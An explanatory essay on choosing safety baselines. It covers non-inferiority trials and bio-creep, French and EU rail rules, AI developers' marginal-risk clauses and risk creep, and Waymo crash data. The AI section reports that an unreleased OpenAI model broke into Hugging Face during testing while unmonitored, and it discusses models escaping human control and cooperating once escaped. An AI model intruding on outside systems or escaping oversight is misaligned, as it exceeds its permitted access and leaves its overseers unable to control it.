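Gladstone and Vach examined how well the margins in 174 trials protect patients. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the standard, and simulated each trial 10,000 times. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse than the standard. The median was higher in psychiatry (63%) and lower in cancer research (40%).

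Those percentages depend heavily on the assumption. When Gladstone and Vach assumed that only half of the new treatments were worse, an average of 36% of those that passed were worse. Evidence from real trials favours this milder assumption. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, set out to look for a decline in trials registered over seven years, and the group later estimated that the average new treatment was about as good as the standard one. Another team reached the same result from 170 published trials. So margins are often wide enough to permit bio-creep, but there is little sign that it has made medicine worse in general.

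Effectiveness can decline in one field even when the average change across fields is zero. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about heart stents and artificial valves, because manufacturers may test each generation only against the previous one. In many of the trials, there was no clear benefit to justify a loss of effectiveness.

The usual remedy is to hold the comparator fixed. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends that a network of hospitals testing new antibiotics use the same high-quality comparator throughout. If every drug in the example had to be within 5 points of the original 80%, the second one, at 72%, would fail because it is 8 points below. However many drugs followed, the total loss could not exceed 5 points unless a trial gave a wrong result. For migraine drugs, *A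 victim of its own progress* proposes basing the margin partly on the comparator's original placebo trials, so that researchers still consider how much better than a placebo the comparator was.

A fixed comparator can become outdated, for instance when bacteria grow resistant to an old antibiotic or a clearly better drug arrives. Researchers then have good reason to replace it, but the replacement should be a treatment proven to work, not just the latest one to pass a comparison.

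### The rail rule: at least as good overall

Railway engineers have a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing comparable ones. French law uses the near-synonym GAME, "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG, the French government's technical service for cable and guided transport, traces the duty for urban systems to a 2003 decree.

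The agency's current guide, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), limits which systems engineers can use as a reference. They must compare a metro with a metro and a tram with a tram. The reference system must itself be safe, and must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Engineers must also account for improvements in engineering standards since it opened, so the baseline rises over time.

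The guide also limits which trade-offs count towards "overall" safety. A builder may make up for one structural weakness with a strength elsewhere, but may not offset a higher risk of collisions or derailments by protecting pedestrians better. The guide treats accidents that can hurt many people separately because they are more serious and the public reacts to them more strongly.

STRMTG also refuses to count the lives that a new line saves by drawing people off the roads. This is a real drawback of the rule, because a tram slightly more dangerous than older trams could still save lives if enough drivers switched to it. Anyone who looked only at expected harm would approve such a tram. STRMTG argues that giving credit for those lives would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Roads are so much more dangerous than rails that almost any tram could pass with that credit.

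The European Union (2013) allows a similar comparison in its regulation on rail risk assessment. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must "still qualify for approval" today. It must also have similar functions and operate under similar conditions. If engineers can't show that the new system is at least as safe, they must find additional safety measures. Comparison is one of three ways to justify a design, and engineers may also use recognised codes of practice or estimate the risk directly. Because of the approval condition, matching the safety of an existing system is enough only if that system would itself still be acceptable today.

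### Signs of a badly chosen baseline

The easiest warning sign to spot is a missing baseline. "Our service is safer" and "symptoms fell by half" both leave the listener to supply one, and many listeners will assume a comparison with seeing a professional when the evidence is a comparison with being on a waiting list. Asking "compared with what?" often reveals the problem.

A baseline is also suspect if it is the worst available option. A company that compares its health service with no help at all has chosen the 12 as its baseline when a 10, a 9.9 and a 5 were available. That comparison is fair for people who would otherwise get no help, but misleading for the 300 who could see a professional. Similarly, comparing an automated car with drunk drivers would do little to show whether a sober driver should switch to one.

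Sometimes the baseline changes from one claim to the next. Bio-creep is the clearest case, and AI developers who compare themselves with their latest rivals run a similar risk. A listener can ask how the new product compares with the baseline from five years ago.

The hardest sign to detect is that the speaker helped cause the conditions used as the baseline. Suppose the health authority that introduces the online service had also cut the number of professionals. It can point out that harm has fallen from 9.9 to 8 per 1,000 since the service began. But harm was 6.4 before the cuts, so the authority is taking credit for repairing part of the damage it did. A company that had nothing to do with the cuts could fairly use 9.9 as its baseline, but the fair baseline for the authority is 6.4, the rate before its own cuts.

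## When the comparison is with other AI developers

A patient choosing between two health services can reasonably judge one against the other. A rival's product is a more troublesome baseline for an AI company deciding how carefully to guard its own model, because its rivals can use that model as their baseline too. Each company may then truthfully report that it adds very little risk while the total risk keeps rising.

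Marginal risk came into AI policy partly through the narrower question of whether developers should release open models. A developer opens a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anybody can run and alter a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, and terrorists may get some of them. But textbooks and search engines can also help terrorists, so an open model's marginal risk is only the risk it adds to what such sources already create. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, count Kapoor, Bommasani and others' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) among the works that brought the idea into discussions of advanced AI.

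Williams and her colleagues wrote their review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are. They are concerned specifically about using a competitor's model as the baseline.

### Before modern AI or after it

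In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen separate two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the riskiest models that people can already use.

Suppose that with the technology of 2023, the chance of a certain kind of attack was 1% each year. Developers then release ten models in turn, each raising the chance by half a percentage point. All the developers follow a rule against releasing a model that adds more than one point.

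| Model | Yearly chance of an attack | Points added, post-AI baseline | Points added, pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tenth | 6% | 0.5 | 5 |

All ten models pass against the post-AI baseline, even though an attack ends up six times as likely as it was at the start. The third model already fails against the pre-AI baseline. This build-up of risk through small steps is called *risk creep*. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to it. Bio-creep in drug trials also happens because the comparator changes.

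The post-AI baseline is still the right one for some decisions. If the first nine models are open, nobody can withdraw them, so holding back the tenth would leave the chance at 5.5%, not 1%. Releasing the tenth adds half a point, but all ten together add five. Unless somebody tracks that total, it can become intolerable without any one release appearing to be the cause.

Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They recommend that developers state their baseline clearly and disclose more about what drives the risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, since choosing a baseline does not reduce it.

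### What the companies' frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. The six are from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

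Some references to other developers are indirect. Amazon asks whether a model gives an attacker material help beyond publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Microsoft explicitly mentions open models. Google DeepMind may adjust its security if a model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

Meta builds the comparison into its "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. An attacker could use either one to cause a catastrophe, so on a literal reading neither is critical, even though withholding both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

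Only Anthropic and OpenAI explain in their frameworks why a rival's conduct should matter. In 2023, Anthropic included a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, and would have acted on it only in consultation with governments. It broadened the exception in October 2024 and kept the broader form in version 2.2 of its policy, in May 2025. OpenAI first included such a clause in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

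| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a capability threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Developed or released a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards |
| Proof | No standard stated | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it |
| Limit on the relaxation | None stated | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
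| Duties that follow | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, and press the US government to regulate it down to acceptable levels | Announce the change, and share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger |

OpenAI has to establish more before relaxing its safeguards than Anthropic would have, but Anthropic would have had to do more afterwards, by acknowledging how large the total risk was and working to reduce it. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is weaker than it looks. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep that promise with very few of its own, so nearly all the protection comes from the condition about overall risk.

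Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover models at the Critical level, the highest in the framework, but only under the conditions in the table. OpenAI also sets a high threshold for "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

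Rivals' conduct can influence OpenAI even without the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that judges whether a release has sufficient safeguards, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. To do this, it reviews "any public evidence" of how those companies safeguard their models, which is a looser test than rigorous confirmation.

The framework also uses both baselines. OpenAI places a model at the High level for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, which is a pre-AI baseline. But when the panel decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers the models on the market now. A rival's release can therefore reduce the safeguards OpenAI applies to its model without lowering the model's risk classification.

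### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It decided to do so because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing, and because it had concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

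OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by mid-November. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and the document still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model advances to the next stage, and new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The clause on competitors therefore seems to remain in force for now, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will keep it in the new version.

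OpenAI has since published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the laws of California and the European Union. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it has no clause about relaxing safeguards because a rival has weak ones. But OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the "foundation" of its approach when it published the new one in May, so the omission doesn't cancel the older framework's clause. EU rules also leave some room for comparison with other developers. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as permitting a company to compare its models with open ones when it decides how well to secure its own against theft, but they find it less clear whether the same goes for other safeguards.

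### Three steps, each of them hard

Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses both rest on the claim that relaxing safeguards would hardly change the total risk. To support that claim, according to Williams and colleagues, a company would have to complete three steps:

1. Determine that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold.
2. Determine that the rival's model lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Determine that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

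Companies struggle to judge what even their own models can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them. Constantin reports that in 2026 OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company knows less about a rival's model and may have to rely on the rival's own publications, in which the rival may exaggerate the model's abilities. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it weakens its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, would help.

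The dangerous mistake at the second step is to underestimate the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders who test the finished model may not notice others that took effect before release. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.

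The third step depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and an equally capable, poorly guarded model is already available. The company may argue that he will use that one instead. That argument holds only if he knows what the other model can do, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. Running an open model may also require computing equipment and skills that he lacks.

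With accidents, total harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose two companies have ten million users each. One company's model seriously harms one user in a million and the other's harms ten in a million, so 110 people are harmed in total. If the first company lets its rate rise to nine in a million, its model is still the safer of the two, but the total rises to 190.

This objection has less force against OpenAI's clause than against the general practice. The clause covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so it excludes bad health advice and harm to users' mental health, which Williams and colleagues give as examples of accidents. But it does include loss of control over a model, where the risks from different developers add up in the same way. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that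 at least one of two such models escapes is 1.99%, assuming the risks are independent. Two escaped models might also exchange code and become harder to stop than either alone.

Companies have a financial reason to conclude that all three steps favour them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires. A company paying for such monitoring will be tempted to conclude that its rivals do not pay for it and that it achieves little.

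### When every company compares

Total risk could rise even if every assessment were flawless. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In a race to the bottom, one developer drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid falling behind, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In the slower version, many companies each relax their safeguards in a small, defensible way, and nobody is responsible for adding up the changes.

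European railway engineers also compare a new system with an existing one, but the existing system must itself be acceptably safe. Under the AI companies' clauses, by contrast, a competitor becomes relevant only when its safeguards are too weak. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

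Courts may not accept the comparison either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some legal systems would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect him. An AI company that recognised a risk and later weakened its safeguards would be in an especially poor position, because it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

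### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and now treats competitors' conduct as a reason for the policy's whole structure. In version 3.4 (July 2026), the company explains that it had previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. That account is a little too simple, because version 2.2 contained a commitment on absolute risk but also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones.

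The current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic commits to following the industry-wide list only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans nearly match what it recommends for the whole industry. It expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation on models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it gives no guarantee. The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic promises protections for these models at least as strong as those it already applies to the lesser danger, but it recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-funded attackers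 would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably require much tighter security against theft.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic followed the strict standard by default, though a competitor's recklessness could justify departing from it. Now Anthropic follows its own plan by default, and the stricter standard applies only if competitors act responsibly.

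Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem, meaning that no developer can secure alone a result that all of them could secure together. Total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

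A critic can reply that Anthropic gave up a firm commitment because it anticipated a problem, and that its competitors can cite the same problem and count Anthropic among the causes. Anthropic answers that a promise it could not keep alone would protect nobody. It still publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models and weigh it against their benefits, so outsiders can follow that risk, but it no longer promises to keep it below a set level. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, though competitors can't rely on that as they could on a commitment.

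### Small steps and many developers

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a test for dangerous AI. Their moral objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. If a laboratory's poor security gave it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, few people would think its conduct became acceptable once it learned that another laboratory was just as careless. Marginal risk wouldn't excuse it either, because a second such laboratory raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, almost as much as the first did. Other developers' recklessness makes a newcomer's added risk negligible only when the harm is close to certain without the newcomer, and that case needs a moral argument about whether "someone else would do it" is ever a defence.

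A more practical objection is that a company can pass the test by taking smaller steps. Under the rule in the ten-model example, a model that added two points would fail, but four models that added half a point each would pass, even though they would increase the danger by the same total. A limit per year instead of per release would prevent this for a single company.

Limiting how much risk each company may add would not limit the total risk from the industry. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by about ten points a month, even though every company has kept to its allowance. The allowance would have to shrink whenever a new developer appeared, and no company can enforce that on the others. Somebody would have to set a limit for the whole industry.

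Critics also point out that there are only about three to ten leading developers. If they share responsibility for the risk equally, each accounts for between a tenth and a third of it. A tenth of a serious risk of human extinction is still a serious risk, so on this view a company should stop even if it counts only its marginal risk.

### What the third developer adds

The equal-share estimate is roughly right for small, independent risks. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, about a third of the total. The estimate is far off when the risks are large, as a simple model shows.

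Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides what happens. With a probability of 10% its system is aligned and prevents any misaligned one from arising later, and otherwise everybody dies. If the developers' chances of success are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is 0.2ⁿ, so:

probability of doom = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

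| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Probability of doom | Points added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.86% | 0.58 |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the 89.28 total. If any one of the three withdrew, the probability of doom would fall by the same 2.88 points, so each can truthfully call its own contribution small. These three contributions add up to 8.64 points, which leaves out another 80.64 points that the developers could remove if all three stopped together.

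The probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which means that one developer's success or failure is no evidence about the others' chances. But the leading companies use similar technology. If the 80% reflects doubt about whether that technology can produce a superintelligence at all, then either every developer succeeds or none does, and the probability of doom is 72% however many developers there are.

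The model also holds the 10% chance of alignment constant, but competition might make every developer less careful. If a third developer's arrival reduced that chance to 5% for all three, the probability of doom would be 94.24%, and the arrival would have added 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

Defenders of the more safety-minded companies say that this misses their argument, which is that their work improves the odds of a good outcome, not that it does little extra harm. The model can accommodate this. Suppose all three developers are equally likely to be first, with a probability of 33.07% each, but the newcomer has a 40% chance of producing an aligned system and the other two have a 10% chance. The probability of doom is then 0.3307 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6), or about 79.4%, which is seven points lower than with two developers.

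If the newcomer's chance of getting alignment right is 15%, however, the result is 87.6%, higher than the 86.4% without it. The newcomer is 50% more likely than its rivals to get alignment right, but it still makes matters worse because its presence also makes it more likely that somebody builds the system. It would need a chance of about 18.7% to break even. A second developer joining a single rival would need 40%, and a fourth joining three would need only 12.3%.

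Anthropic's reasoning therefore depends on a condition that people can dispute. A developer that is moderately more careful than the others can improve the odds by taking part in a crowded field, but it would have to be far more careful to do so in a nearly empty one. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate their competitors'. The model also leaves out some of what Anthropic hopes to achieve, such as safety research that other companies could use.

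The size of the danger also affects how hard it would be for developers to stop together. A company that believed it had a 72% chance of killing everyone, itself included, would have little reason to go ahead first, and would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts. A company that put the danger at 2% and expected enormous profits might prefer to go ahead even if everyone else stopped, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's commitment to follow its stricter recommendations when it is confident that others do suits a stag hunt. If competitors would profit from cheating, the commitment also requires someone who can detect it.

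## Measuring whether outcomes improve: automated driving

Researchers have been able to test the comparative standard against data more fully in automated driving than almost anywhere else, because car crashes happen every day and police forces and insurers have counted them for decades. By contrast, nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI developer's safeguards have prevented. Some basic questions remain open even in automated driving.

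These cars drive with nobody at the wheel, in certain areas and under certain conditions. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project.

### An average driver or a careful one

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry proposed that the authorities should license automated driving only if it promised to do less harm than human drivers do, which the commission called a *positive balance of risks*. The commission also wanted to keep reducing harm until none was left, but it did not consider unavoidable remaining risks a reason to keep the cars off the road if the balance was positive.

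That comparison depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. Suppose people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones drive 10% of all miles and have 40% of all crashes. If the average is 10 crashes per million miles, these drivers have 40 per million and everybody else has about 6.7. An automated car with 8 crashes per million miles would then crash 20% less often than the average driver. But it would increase crashes by 20% on trips where it replaced a sober, attentive driver, and reduce them by 80% on trips where it replaced a drunk, exhausted or distracted one.

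The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the higher standard by requiring ministers to draw up safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without the cars. The Act gives no figure for "careful and competent" and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

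British courts already judge motorists by what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and they can apply that standard to a single crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. According to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026), federal investigators are considering whether the car showed the caution that people expect in a school area. Applying the British standard would mean deciding whether a careful driver who saw the SUV and the other children would have slowed down more. Checking for a positive balance of risks would not answer that question, because it relies on averages and would count the crash only as one more entry in the statistics.

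A careful driver is a difficult baseline to use because nobody knows how often one crashes. Police record how many drivers in crashes were drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. To evaluate how well its cars avoid collisions, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but it can't calculate such a driver's crash rate from real traffic. The large comparisons of real crashes therefore use the average driver.

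### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to measure, because they are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the calculation for a fleet that has killed nobody goes as follows:

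1. Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. The chance of a death in any one mile is then p = 0.0000000109.
2. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−pn).
3. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than people, this chance must be 5% or less. Otherwise cars as deadly as people could too easily have got the same clean record by luck.
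4. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Cars five times as safe as human drivers could still fail this test, since they would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

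Showing that the cars are *better* takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure as 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20%. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 54.5 people and the safer cars about 43.6. The number of deaths varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the gap of 10.9 deaths is only just large enough to rule out luck with 95% confidence. Even then, cars that really were 20% safer would fail the test about half the time, because slightly more deaths than expected would make the gap too small. The 2020 paper objects that RAND and others used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, though this matters less for 44 deaths than for three.

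People can also dispute the human rate. Driverless Future, a website on automated vehicles, objects that RAND counted 35,091 deaths when it should have counted the 32,166 crashes that caused them, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. The human rate also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. This would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles, because it takes fewer miles to show that a machine is no worse than people when the human rate is higher. The rate had risen sharply during the pandemic, partly because some people drove faster, drunk or without seat belts.

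### RAND's case against waiting

If proof takes so long, a government has to decide what to allow in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing automated cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled US road deaths in 500 scenarios, varying how the cars are introduced, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*).

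Waiting to introduce automated cars did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions the researchers explored. At best, the totals were comparable, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over the first 15 years, introducing the cars early saved lives in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

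Part of the advantage comes from assuming that cars improve faster once they are widely used. To see how much can depend on this, suppose, as a simplified case, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on trips that automated cars could take over. One country immediately switches all those trips to cars that are 10% safer. Another waits ten years for cars that are 75% safer.

| What happens in the first country | Lives saved after 15 years, compared with waiting |
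|---|---|
| Its cars become 75% safer after ten years | 1,000 more |
| Experience on the road makes them 75% safer after five years | 4,250 more |
| A scandal in the second year leads to a ban from the end of that year until year 15 | 3,550 fewer |

The ban is plausible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Each crash was enough to damage public confidence and end a company's programme. Neither led to a general ban, but a government that allows cars only slightly safer than human drivers has to consider how the public will react to the deaths they still cause.

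RAND's two studies are also awkward to combine. The method that gives 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement gives about 22 billion for a 10% improvement, which would take the 100-car test fleet about a thousand years. A regulator could therefore never establish from deaths during testing that a car was 10% better. The case for early admission needs other evidence that the cars are better at all, because cars that were 10% worse would look much the same at first.

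### What Waymo reports

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. They had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

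Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault. The reductions in injury crashes vary a good deal by type:

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
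| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The newsletter Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, in many cases while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

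With 183 injury crashes, chance has little effect on the result. If the human benchmark is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, with only three crashes, the interval is about 85% to 99%. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That is consistent with the data on serious injuries, but for injuries of any kind, the cars are between five and six times as safe in the same data.

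Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Most of the crash counts come from reports that US regulators require. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the figures but concedes that outside analysis would be more credible.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, followed with an outside analysis in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

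The three researchers' main problem was that companies report scratches no ordinary motorist would mention, while human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. The researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes from all operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Federal records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes with a firm yes and 16% of those with a no, which suggests the judgements were not arbitrary. They were still subjective, however, and often based on accounts with little detail.

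That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Crashes with an injury were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own estimate.

Results based on only a few crashes are much less certain. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's later data suggest fewer crashes with cyclists, but results for one group of road users could still be worse even when the average is good.

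None of this applies to other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage but other operators do not, and that federal rules don't require them to. Outsiders therefore can't calculate those companies' crash rates per mile.

### Disputes about the benchmark

Waymo and IIHS both find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although their estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ about fivefold. Waymo's estimate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS arrive at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area without either adjustment. They also count fewer injury crashes for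 Waymo, because they leave out those that a person probably wouldn't have reported. The reduction in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by theirs, though the two analyses cover different years.

Other differences between the cars and the drivers are harder to correct:

- **Empty cars.** About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. Among cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. That calculation covers several operators and concerns how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its cars also have 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag goes off, and the airbags in its own cars go off whether or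 not anyone is inside.
- **Slower streets.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both IIHS and Waymo exclude freeways, but nobody has the mileage data to match the remaining roads by speed.
- **Crashes without contact.** In October 2025 a Waymo car took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. As Understanding AI recounts, an SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data leave out vehicles that nothing hit. This treats human drivers the same way, but it could miss a danger that is more typical of machines that stop in odd places.

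Whether to count injuries avoided because a robotaxi was empty is a question of principle as well as measurement. Avoiding them is a real benefit to the public, even if it is not evidence of better driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit. In Waymo's figures, the rate for all injury crashes together is 82% below the human rate. At that rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose, provided the extra traffic did not make other drivers crash more.

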